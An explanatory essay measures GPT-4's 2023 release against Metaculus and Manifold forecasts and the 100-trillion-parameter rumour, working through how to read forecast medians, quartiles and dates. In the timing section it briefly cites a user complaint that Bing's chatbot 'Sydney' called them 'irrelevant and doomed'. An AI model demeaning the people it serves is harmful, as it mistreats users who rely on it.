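# GPT-4's release in 2023, measured against forecasts and hype

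## What was released, and what it means for a release to be surprising

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of writing to continue text one piece at a time. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced it on 14 March 2023. People had been guessing about it for a long time. Some had put probabilities on its release date, size and test scores on public forecasting sites, where anyone could check them later. Many more had only heard a rumour that it would be enormous. Whether the release was a surprise depends on which of these expectations we compare it with.

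### The model and its predecessors

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, describes a model that takes text and images as input and writes text in reply. OpenAI had not yet released image input, which it was still testing with a single partner. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got text access under a usage cap, and developers who wanted to use the model in their own software could join a waiting list. Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a dated weblog, quoted the opening of the announcement the same day.

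GPT-4's best-known predecessor was GPT-3, from 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. GPT-2, the model before it, had 1.5 billion. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists GPT-3 as the largest known "dense" language model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every piece of text. Brown and colleagues also trained a range of smaller versions and found that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size. It was then natural to treat the parameter count as a stand-in for ability, and to expect the next model to be many times larger again.

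OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, about a year before it announced GPT-4, as a trial of its rebuilt training system. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on versions of GPT-3.5, so much of the public had been using that model for only four months when GPT-4 arrived. To them, GPT-4 was a much smaller step than it was to someone who had last paid attention in 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

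OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came out with the model and consists largely of test results. A selection, with human percentiles where OpenAI estimated them for the two law exams:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298, about 90th percentile | 213, about 10th |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 163, about 88th percentile | 149, about 40th |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 4 | 1 |
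| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |
| MMLU, knowledge in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| GSM-8K, grade-school mathematics | 92.0% | 57.1% |

The bar exam result made the headlines, but the other results were less consistent. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 in English literature and scored slightly lower on the AMC 10. The GSM-8K gap should also be discounted, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data and let GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI did no special preparation for the exams. It found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the questions during training, so it rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

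OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Forecasts of the model's exam results can be checked against published scores, but forecasts of its parameter count can only be compared with outsiders' estimates. Any error in those estimates will distort the measured surprise.

### The quantities people forecast

Parameters are only one of the things that can grow. A second is the amount of text, which researchers count in tokens, the words and fragments of words into which a model's software cuts its input. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion of them. Put together, the two numbers give a third, the training compute: the total count of arithmetic operations in the training run, or FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model the usual approximation is

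C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Brown and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then has to run backward through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, and that costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total is three times two. With GPT-3's figures the product is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate ignores one component of the network, the attention operation, which typically uses less than a tenth of the compute in models of this kind.

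In some designs, only part of the network processes each token. Researchers call the parameters in that part "active", and N should then count only those. The largest version of T5, an earlier Google model, had 11 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. But only half its parameters were active for each token, and its training compute was 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth of GPT-3's. Forecasting a model's parameter count is therefore different from forecasting its compute. A new model can be smaller than people expected and still use more compute than they expected, if its makers train it on enough additional text.

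Forecasters also asked about ability, and they repeatedly used two tests, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets about 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% when shown five solved examples before each question. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, so guessing earns almost nothing. OpenAI left MATH out of its main table of benchmark results, so forecasts about it have to be checked against another source.

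### How a platform makes one forecast out of many

Metaculus is a website where anyone can estimate the probability of a future event and later receive a score for the estimate. Its staff and moderators try to word each question precisely enough that readers would agree, before and after the event, on what counts as the answer. When the facts remain too unclear to settle a question, the administrators close it as ambiguous and nobody gets a score.

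On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median of the standing forecasts. In an example from its help pages, which ignores weighting, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. If Bailey withdraws, the median drops to 50%, even though neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their forecast. In practice, Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight because recent forecasters have information that earlier ones lacked. One version of the rule numbers the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With a hundred standing forecasts, the newest counts about nineteen times as much as the fiftieth.

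For a question about a quantity or a date, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over the possible answers, rather than giving a single percentage. The platform then combines these curves into one for the community. Half of the combined probability lies below the community median. A quarter lies below the 25th percentile and three quarters below the 75th. The gap between these two percentiles, called the quartiles, shows how unsure the community was, but people who quote old forecasts very often leave the quartiles out.

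### Signed surprise and outcome percentile

The baseline is the prior expectation with which an outcome is compared. The signed surprise is the distance from the baseline to the outcome, positive if there was more than expected or it came earlier, and negative if there was less or it came later. Surprise is measured in percentage points for a test score and in months for a date. For parameters or compute, a ratio is better because sensible people's estimates can differ by a factor of ten.

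Signed surprise ignores how confident the forecasters were. The outcome percentile takes this into account. It is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the actual outcome, so 50 means the outcome hit the median exactly. The probability forecasters gave to the exact outcome would not work as a measure of surprise for quantities on a continuous scale. Any exact value on such a scale has a probability of zero, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* notes, so every outcome would be infinitely surprising.

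In an invented example, a forecasting site asks how many visitors a town's new museum will have in its first year. The community median is 300,000, with quartiles at 200,000 and 450,000. The museum draws 380,000. The signed surprise is +80,000, which puts the result more than a quarter above the median, and the local paper could truthfully report that the museum beat expectations. But the result is still below the upper quartile. If the probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile, the outcome percentile is about 63. The forecasters had therefore given about a 37% chance to an even higher number, so the result should not have startled anyone who had read the whole forecast.

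If the median stays at 300,000 but the quartiles move to 290,000 and 310,000, the signed surprise is still +80,000. But the outcome is now eight times as far from the median as the upper quartile is, so the forecasters got something badly wrong.

Even for a good forecaster, one outcome in four falls above the upper quartile and one in four falls below the lower, so a single result at the 80th percentile is ordinary. Dates are easy to misread because an early arrival counts as a positive surprise but has a *low* percentile, since most of the forecast's probability was on later days.

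### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory limits what someone should believe after a surprising outcome, and the limit applies before the outcome is known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named it "conservation of expected evidence" in an essay of 13 August 2007, which readers of the forum LessWrong later re-ran with a summary as *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The mathematics is much older than the name. The forum's reference entry, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, lists "the law of total expectation" as another term for it.

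In plain words: if you list the beliefs you might hold after an observation, and average them according to how likely you think each result is, you must get back the belief you hold now. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability one would give H after seeing E.

Suppose a reader gives 40% to the claim that AI is advancing faster than most experts think. She is 90% sure that the next model will beat the last one on some test, and she thinks that a success should raise her 40% to 42%. If x is her estimate after a failure, the formula gives 0.40 = 0.42 × 0.90 + x × 0.10, so x = 0.22. A failure would therefore have to lower her estimate by 18 points, while a success would raise it by only 2, because she thought success was much more likely.

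A release can still change someone's mind a great deal. But a common mistake around big product launches is to be ready to treat a high score as proof of rapid progress and to dismiss a low one. Someone who does this expects, on average, to become more convinced that progress is rapid, and so should already be more convinced. This mistake is hard to detect from memory alone, which is a good reason to rely on expectations that people wrote down beforehand.

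### Whose expectations

OpenAI's own staff had the best-informed baseline. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, they predicted its final loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. They fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c to much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. C is the training compute again, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. By OpenAI's account, the final loss was very close to the curve, a signed surprise of about zero. The staff also sorted most of the HumanEval programming problems into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's success on each group. These predictions were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On one reasoning task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

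OpenAI published these predictions together with the results, so outsiders have to take the timing on trust. Predicting loss accurately is also not the same as predicting a bar exam score, and the company conceded that some abilities remain hard to foresee. Still, people inside OpenAI seem to have felt that their plan was working. ForkLog, a news site, reprinted a release-day post by Andrej Karpathy, then an OpenAI employee, who called the model "incredible" and "on trend w.r.t. scaling laws". The two remarks are compatible, because a result can be impressive and still fall on the predicted curve.

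People outside the company had no such curve. Some had made careful forecasts, meaning numbers or probability distributions recorded before the outcome was known, on questions precise enough to settle. Others relied on hype, widely repeated expectations with no probabilities attached and no rule for deciding whether they had come true. One example was the rumour of a model with 100 trillion parameters. GPT-4 could exceed one of these baselines and fall short of the other, even on the same quantity, so whether it beat expectations depends on whose expectations they were.

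## Choosing the forecasts to compare with, and fixing their dates

So many people had guessed about GPT-4 that anyone can find a guess to support their argument. To narrow the choice, a forecast must pass four tests. Someone must have recorded it before the outcome was known, because people tend to remember having expected roughly what happened. It must be a number, or better a distribution, so that we can measure how far it was from the outcome. It needs a rule for settling it, so that people who disagree about GPT-4 can still agree on whether the forecast was right. It must also have a date, because forecasts on public platforms change from week to week and naming the question is not enough to identify one.

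### Which expectations qualify

Metaculus questions do well on all of this except the date.

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as its probability. Each price is timestamped, so it is easy to date, but a yes-or-no market gives only one probability, while a Metaculus question gives a whole probability curve. A market also can't be settled properly unless someone publishes the answer. The market site Polymarket opened a market on GPT-4's parameter count about a month before the release. In late April, *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a newsletter column on forecasting, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed the number.

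The same column reports Nikos Bosse's comparison of Brier scores on 64 questions that ran on both Metaculus and Manifold, a market site that uses play money. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus averaged 0.084 and Manifold 0.107. Metaculus has many more users, and Bosse did not correct for that, so the gap is weak evidence about markets in general.

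One person's forecast can also be a usable baseline. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 2,000 to 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip performing 160 trillion operations per second. Multiplying these ranges gave a distribution for training compute with a median of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's, and quartiles at 3.2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴. The post also gives a single number for GPT-4's MMLU score.

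The post is a less secure record because its author could edit it. He corrected a table after a reader commented under *GPT-4 predictions* that two of its figures seemed to be off by a factor of ten, and he also changed an equation. In *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions*, where he scored himself after the release, he gives his MMLU forecast as 79.4%, but the original post has 78.9%. The half-point difference is small compared with the forecast's error of at least seven points, but only a copy saved before 14 March 2023 could show which figure the post gave at the time.

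OpenAI's forecast of its own model's loss is precise and easy to check, but it passes the first test only if readers trust the company's account of when the forecast was made.

The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters fails most of the tests, and its wording changed as it spread. Alberto Romero described his own part in this in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*. He quoted his source, the chip executive Andrew Feldman, as saying that the model would not be ready for "several years", then wrote that it would come out in "a few years". One can still calculate how many times smaller GPT-4 was than rumoured, but not an outcome percentile, because nobody said how sure they were of the figure.

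Some people refused to give numbers. *gpt-4 prediction*, a post written before the release, argued that nobody could forecast GPT-4's capabilities in a way that was "more than trivially informed", and that precise figures would be gambling at best and at worst would mislead people once the truth came out. This is a good argument against a single confident number, but it is less convincing against a distribution, which someone who knows little can make very wide. Still, readers tend to remember the median and forget the width, so the worry about misleading people is fair.

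### A forecast that came after the event

A platform's last forecast can easily be mistaken for one made before the event. The Metaculus user RyanBeck (2022) opened question 14327, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, on 29 December 2022. Seventy people forecast on it, and Metaculus shows their final median as 1.765 trillion parameters, with quartiles at 1.678 and 1.849 trillion.

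OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's parameter count, but outsiders commonly use 1.8 trillion. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil's essay for the research group Epoch AI, uses it too. Against that figure, the forecast, made by seventy people on the internet, looks almost exactly right. The signed surprise is +2%, and the outcome percentile is about 60 if the probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile.

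The final median on question 14327 does not show that forecasters predicted GPT-4's size before its release. The question closed on 1 January 2025, more than 21 months after the release, and forecasters could revise their answers until then. In mid-2023, leaks put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters. The final median came after those leaks, so any match with 1.8 trillion mostly reflects the leaked figure.

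The quartiles were suspicious anyway, because the upper one is only 10% above the lower, and sensible people could misjudge this quantity by a factor of ten. On another Metaculus question about the same quantity, *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)*, 110 people produced quartiles of 1.4 and 8.9 trillion, a factor of six apart. That forecast is undated, so it can't serve as a baseline either, but its range looks much more like what people would give for a number they didn't know.

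Metaculus makes the problem worse by giving recent forecasts more weight. Under its e^√n rule, the newest ten of seventy standing forecasts carry about half the total weight. Ten people updating after a leak could therefore move the median most of the way to their new forecasts, even if the other sixty never updated theirs.

The remedy is to use a forecast recorded before 14 March 2023. Metaculus keeps a timeline for each question, and for question 14327 it also set a "spot scoring time" of 31 December 2022, when a spot score would evaluate the standing forecast. The question had opened only two days earlier, so the crowd was probably small, but that forecast would at least be unaffected by GPT-4's release. A quotation from the time can also serve. *GPT-4 Predictions*, for example, quotes Metaculus in February 2023 as giving a 50% chance of release by May, so that release-date forecast has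 a known date. Until someone produces a similarly dated forecast for question 14327, the question cannot serve as a baseline for GPT-4's size.

Other questions on the site vary in how much later news could have influenced their forecasts. *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) stopped taking forecasts in September 2021. Metaculus resolved *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (dschwarz, 2022) on release day. Two questions on training compute, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) and *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022), were still open well after the release.

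| Author | Quantity | Opened | Closed or resolved | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Date | 18 June 2021 | 1 September 2021 | 37 | Ambiguous |
| Tamay | Compute | 19 January 2022 | 23 October 2023 | 43 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Barnett | Compute | 29 November 2022 | 1 January 2025 | 24 | Ambiguous |
| dschwarz | Date | 27 December 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 129 | 14 March 2023 |
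| RyanBeck | Parameters | 29 December 2022 | 1 January 2025 | 70 | Ambiguous |

Only the two date questions had stopped taking forecasts by the end of release day. For the other three, the final median may reflect events in 2023 or 2024 more than what people expected before the release.

Clean readings from different dates measure different things. Comparing GPT-4 with a forecast from the day before its release shows how much the announcement added to what people knew. A 2021 forecast also takes in everything that happened in between, including ChatGPT. Both comparisons are valid, but a writer who switches between them without saying so can make the same release look dull or astonishing.

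### What an ambiguous result does

Metaculus resolved question 14327 as ambiguous on 17 January 2025. Since April 2023 it has had a separate label, "annulled", for cases where the facts are clear but the question is faulty. Metaculus does not score forecasts on either kind of question.

The site's track record therefore leaves out that forecast, along with forecasts of other quantities that companies keep secret. A forecaster who expects OpenAI to stay silent also has little reason to work carefully and can enter the latest rumour without risk.

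An unscored forecast can still be a good baseline. Metaculus resolved Barnett's 2021 date question as ambiguous on 1 January 2023, before the release, but the question's last forecast dates from 2021 and OpenAI's announcement date is public, so anyone can now compare the two. A resolved question may also lack a confirmed answer. Metaculus settled Tamay's compute question at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP although OpenAI has published no figure, and it resolved Barnett's question on the same quantity as ambiguous.

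Scores, where they exist, also need some care. For the date question that ran until the release, Metaculus gave the community's forecast 10.4 points, on a scale where a flat distribution earns 0 and the best possible score is 183. The score is low partly because Metaculus averages it over the question's whole scheduled life and counts zero for every day after an early resolution. This question ran for 77 of its 369 scheduled days, so the 10.4 corresponds to an average of about 50 while it was open. Metaculus also warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

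### Small crowds and private knowledge

The questions in the table drew between 24 and 129 forecasters over their lifetimes, so fewer people will have had an active forecast on any given day before the release. Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel, but they don't cancel if everyone is wrong in the same direction, and a few dozen enthusiasts who read the same forums may well share their mistakes. Random changes in the median seem less of a concern, at least for the one question with two readings to compare. An earlier copy of Barnett's compute question at Metaculus shows 21 forecasters and a median of 3.95 billion petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). With 24 forecasters, the median was 3.89 billion, less than 2% lower.

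A crowd can also include people who already know the answer. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a post by a Manifold employee, describes conversations at two social gatherings with people who claimed to be trading on inside information about the release. One of them had bet everything on a specific date and lost, allegedly because OpenAI delayed the launch. The traders used anonymous accounts, so the employee could only suspect that they had placed some of the large bets on an early release that February. He added that a clever insider would have bought gradually near the current price, because sudden large bets earn less.

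The secret mostly held. The chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February was running on GPT-4, but Manifold's market on whether it was stayed at 50 to 60%.

Another forecaster took part in two forecasting competitions that asked about MMLU, but later wrote that he had abstained from that question because he had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did. Others argued about whether he should have abstained. One reader wanted insiders to bet because their bets make a forecast more accurate. Another replied that people who have promised to keep a secret must not reveal it through a market either. His abstention helps us measure surprise, because the aim is to learn what people expected without access to the result. An insider's bet would have moved the forecast towards the truth and made the public look better informed than it was.

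### How good careful forecasts are

A forecast that passes the four tests can be checked, but it may not be accurate. There is some evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts from just after GPT-4's release. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned a prize tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the forecasts as they stood when each question closed.

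He tested for bias with outcome percentiles, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions if forecasters lean neither way. Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias, but errors in opposite directions had offset each other. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, by an amount that chance could explain.

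The tournament's forecasts were poor. They averaged 0.701 on the logarithmic score Prieto used, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about quantities and dates. A flat distribution over the allowed range scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts beat it. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic, with the result more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th.

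Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 in this tournament. This is somewhat reassuring for the GPT-4 questions, most of which had a number of forecasters in or near that range, though the whole crowd could still have shared a mistake. He also did not find that forecasts were significantly less accurate when the answer was about two years away rather than within one year.

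Forecasts about AI look somewhat better on yes-or-no questions. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo in which Metaculus' forecasts on AI had a Brier score of 0.160. A forecaster who knew little more than how often earlier questions had resolved "yes" would have scored 0.248. Metaculus' users therefore had skill at forecasting AI, although their advantage was smaller than on other subjects.

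A careful forecast, then, deserves more weight than a rumour, but its median is not an unbiased baseline. Benchmark results tended to land above the median in this tournament, so the record would lead us to expect a model to beat a benchmark forecast by a modest amount. But correcting every forecast by a fixed amount would be rash, because Prieto's conclusions rest on a few dozen questions and nobody else had thoroughly checked them. Also, instead of the community median, he scored an aggregate that weights forecasters by a model of their skill. The tournament offers even less guidance on GPT-4's training compute. Its compute questions covered things like chip prices and the world's fastest supercomputers, many of which run physical simulations and have little to do with training language models.

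## Timing: whether GPT-4 came early or late

GPT-4 was released nearly seven months later than one Metaculus forecast and about two months earlier than another. OpenAI announced the release publicly, and nobody disputes the date.

### Three forecasts from one platform

OpenAI released GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so by the summer of 2021 a fourth model seemed due before long. The 37 people who answered Barnett's question that summer had a final median forecast of 21 August 2022, and GPT-4 came 205 days after that. When the question closed on 1 September 2021, they expected to wait a little under a year, but the wait was 18 months.

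The quartiles on Barnett's question were 5 April and 26 November 2022, so the release also fell 108 days after the upper one. How unusual that is depends on how much probability the forecasters put on distant dates. If their curve had a normal shape above the median, the release falls at about the 92nd percentile. If it had a longer tail, in which the remaining probability halves every 97 days (the gap between the median and the upper quartile), the release falls at about the 88th. Either way, a good forecaster should see an outcome this late about one time in ten.

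By February 2023, forecasters expected GPT-4 to come later than it did. *GPT-4 Predictions* quoted Metaculus that month as giving a 50% chance of release by May and about 93% by the end of the year. "By May" could mean the start of the month or the end, so GPT-4 was 48 to 78 days early. The post took the forecast to mean a launch around the middle of the year, which adds another month or so, and its author later wrote that the model had come sooner than he expected.

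The two percentages may come from different questions. The 93% could be the forecast for another Metaculus question, *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?*, a yes-or-no question that drew 151 forecasters. The 50% figure is enough to estimate roughly where the release date fell in the forecast distribution. The post appeared about a month before the release. If the chance of release was the same each day until GPT-4 arrived, forecasters gave a release by 14 March a probability between 15% and 23%. By that estimate, GPT-4 came early, but not remarkably so.

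The last forecast before the release comes from a Metaculus question on the release date, which Metaculus resolved the day GPT-4 came out. The median forecast was 18 March, with quartiles at 13 and 29 March, so GPT-4 was four days early, at about the 29th percentile. All three forecasts were careful and none was badly wrong, but GPT-4 was late relative to the first and early relative to the other two.

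### The deadline on the 2021 question

The most likely reason Barnett's question resolved ambiguously is that it had a deadline. Its title is conditional ("If GPT-4 is created"), and its resolution on New Year's Day 2023 suggests that it covered only announcements up to the end of 2022 and lapsed when none came. If so, some forecasters may have estimated when GPT-4 would appear *given* that it appeared by then. Those who thought it quite likely to appear in 2023 would have had to ignore that possibility, and the median would be too early.

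Suppose the forecasters privately gave a 25% chance that GPT-4 would be announced in 2023 or later. The recorded curve then describes only the other 75%, so they saw an even chance of an announcement by the date with two thirds of the curve before it (0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5). That date is around 25 October 2022, which makes GPT-4 140 days late. GPT-4 was early only if the forecasters thought it more likely than not that OpenAI wouldn't have announced it by mid-March 2023.

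A strict cut-off also fits the curve badly. If forecasters could not put any probability after 31 December, a quarter of the total must have fallen in the last five weeks of 2022, nearly three times as much per day as in the three months before. People may have crowded their guesses against the deadline, but it is more plausible that the permitted range extended past it, in which case the median may need no correction. It is therefore fairly safe to say that GPT-4 came later than the median forecast, though the figure of 205 days could be a couple of months too large.

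### Why an expected date moves later

Between the 2021 forecast and the one quoted in February 2023, the expected date moved back by eight or nine months. Forecasters could have produced that shift without changing their minds about OpenAI at all. Each day without an announcement rules out one more date, and the probability that had been on that date has to go to the later ones. If F(t) is the share of the original forecast that lay before day t, and nothing has happened by day s, the new median m is the day for which

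F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

The 2021 forecast gave a 25% chance that GPT-4 would be announced by 5 April 2022. With no announcement by that date, the updated median was the original forecast's 62.5th percentile, or about 8 October. On 21 August, the original median, the updated median was 26 November.

After 26 November the answer depends on the shape of the tail. With the long tail described above, the median release date is always 97 days away, so it was 3 March 2023 on 26 November and 23 May on 15 February, which agrees with the February forecast of "50% by May". The match is partly luck, because the tail is an assumption and by then forecasters had seen ChatGPT and heard plenty of rumours. Still, the passage of time alone could have changed the forecast from one by which GPT-4 was late to one by which it was early.

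An expected date can predictably drift later without violating conservation of expected evidence, because a small chance of a large change in the other direction balances the drift. With that tail, the chance of an announcement on any one day is about 0.7% and the average remaining wait is about 140 days. Each day there is a 0.7% chance that the announcement comes, moving the expected date about 140 days earlier, and a 99.3% chance that the expected date slips by one day, so the average change is about zero.

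### The Manifold markets through the winter

Manifold's launch-date markets were mostly on whether GPT-4 would come out before some deadline, so each day without a release left less time for one. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, towards the end of 2022 traders were optimistic about a quick release, but their confidence declined in the new year.

That decline could have happened without anyone becoming more pessimistic about OpenAI's pace, because prices on a fixed deadline fall as days pass without a release. Suppose that on 1 December a trader gives a 50% chance of release by 1 March, and assumes the same chance of release each day until it happens. If nothing has come out by 15 January, half of the 90 days are gone and the trader should now say 29%.

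Forecasters had little official information about the release date. *GPT-4 Predictions* quotes a January interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked when GPT-4 would come out and replied only that OpenAI would release it once it was confident of doing so safely. *gpt-4 prediction* repeated a more specific rumor, "word on the street" that the launch would come "sometime in early 2023". The rumor was correct, but "early 2023" covers so many weeks that the prediction was an easy one.

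In February the Manifold prices spiked when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, which many people guessed was GPT-4. Traders kept placing large bets on an early launch through the month, and some of them may have had inside information. Traders remained very unsure whether GPT-4 would be released before March, and it wasn't. Prices jumped again on 9 March, and the cause of that jump is well documented.

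### The week before the release

On Thursday, 9 March 2023, Microsoft Germany held an online event for business customers, where its chief technology officer, Andreas Braun, casually mentioned that "we will introduce GPT-4 next week". Hahn (2023) reported the remark in *GPT-4 is coming next week*, for the German technology site Heise. Braun had the week right, as OpenAI announced GPT-4 the following Tuesday. He also promised that the models would handle video, which GPT-4 could not do at launch.

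A day later, *OpenAI Hints at Upcoming GPT-4 Large Language Model Release Date* (2023) linked his remark to an event about AI and work that Microsoft had scheduled for 16 March. Microsoft declined to comment, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 reveal*. GPT-4 was released two days before the event.

Anyone who fully believed Braun should have put nearly all their probability on 13 to 17 March. In the Metaculus community's final forecast, only a quarter of the probability lay between the afternoon of Monday 13 March and the afternoon of Saturday 18 March, and half lay later still. Some forecasters probably doubted a remark that Microsoft would not confirm, and others had not come back to the site. If the forecast was still the same on the morning of the release, more than a quarter of the probability was on days that had already passed, and only people who had stopped updating could have left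 it there. Excluding those days moves the median to roughly 24 March, which makes GPT-4 about ten days early.

This points to a more general problem with using the last forecast before an event. Someone who updates every day puts no probability on days that have already passed, so their median is never in the past. The event therefore always happens before their median date or on it. The final forecast was almost certain to make GPT-4 look early, whatever OpenAI did. The size of the surprise does carry some information, but mostly about how well OpenAI kept its launch date secret, and the date was largely known after 9 March.

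A forecast from a date fixed in advance avoids the problem, because the release can then fall before or after the median. Metaculus had set such a date for this question, 29 December 2022, two days after the question opened. The February figure is second best. Its date depends on when a blogger happened to write, but he chose it without knowing when GPT-4 would be released.

### Which event counts as GPT-4's arrival

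All of these comparisons use the announcement date because the two date questions specified it. But Bing's users had been talking to an early version of GPT-4 since February without knowing it. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote on the afternoon of 14 March that anyone who had tried the new Bing's preview in the previous five weeks had used the model in this early form, GeekWire reported.

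Five weeks before 14 March is 7 February, when Altman appeared at Microsoft to discuss the new search engine, according to a photo caption in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023). A reposted copy of Mehdi's statement in *Confirmed* has "six weeks", but that would be a week before Altman's appearance, so five is more likely to be right.

If 7 February counts as the arrival, GPT-4 came 170 days after the 2021 median forecast instead of 205. The February forecast no longer makes sense, because GPT-4 had already arrived when forecasters gave even odds that it would not come until May. Forecasters could reasonably object that Microsoft had admitted only a limited set of users and had not told them which model they were using.

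The first public use may have been even earlier. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India during 2022, against OpenAI's advice. Users there were certainly talking to a Microsoft chatbot, though not necessarily GPT-4. Fortune (2023) describes a 23 November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum from a user whom a bot named Sydney had called "irrelevant and doomed".

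If that bot ran on GPT-4, the model reached the public no more than 94 days after the 2021 median, and just inside the upper quartile. But the complaint doesn't establish which model Sydney used. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun its Indian tests in late 2020 with "earlier models". That statement doesn't specify what Microsoft was testing there two years later. OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, so the bot could have run on GPT-4.

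Using the end of training as GPT-4's date changes the result most. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, says training ended in August 2022, the same month as the 2021 median forecast. By this measure, GPT-4 came somewhere between 20 days early and 10 days late. This slightly overstates how well the forecasters judged OpenAI's technical progress, because they were predicting an announcement and would sensibly have allowed some time between the end of training and the launch. If they allowed three months, they in effect expected training to end in May 2022, and it ended about three months late, so OpenAI's caution in releasing the model explains only part of their error.

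Most of the delay after August was OpenAI's own choice. That month it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour. It was still running internal tests on the launch version on 10 March, the day after Braun's remark. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before the launch, partly because it worried about setting off a race with other developers. It also considered waiting another six months but decided against it. Had it waited, GPT-4 would have come out in mid-September 2023, at least three and a half months late by the February forecast and also late by the 2021 forecast, even though the model would have finished training on the same day.

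Forecasting the release date of a product like this one therefore involves a guess about research and a guess about management. The August date is better evidence of whether AI was advancing faster than people expected in 2021, although it is unclear how long a gap forecasters had allowed for. The announcement date is the one to use for judging how well the public foresaw the launch. The table compares the 2021 forecast with both dates and with Bing's preview.

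| Baseline | Date recorded | Expected date | Event | Signed surprise (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 question, final median | 1 September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | Announcement, 14 March 2023 | −205 |
| 2021 question, final median | 1 September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | Bing preview, 7 February 2023 | −170 |
| 2021 question, final median | 1 September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | End of training, August 2022 | −10 to +20 |
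| "50% by May", as quoted on LessWrong | February 2023 | 1 to 31 May 2023 | Announcement | +48 to +78 |
| Press reading of Braun's remark | 10 March 2023 | 16 March 2023 | Announcement | +2 |
| Last median before the release | By 14 March 2023 | 18 March 2023 | Announcement | +4 |

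## Size: the crowd forecasts, the 100-trillion-parameter rumour and the later estimates

GPT-4's size is known only from outside estimates, which disagree. But the expectations were so far apart that the choice of estimate often makes little difference in judging them. The rumoured 100 trillion parameters were 500 times the 200 billion that one careful forecaster thought most likely.

### Where the 100 trillion came from

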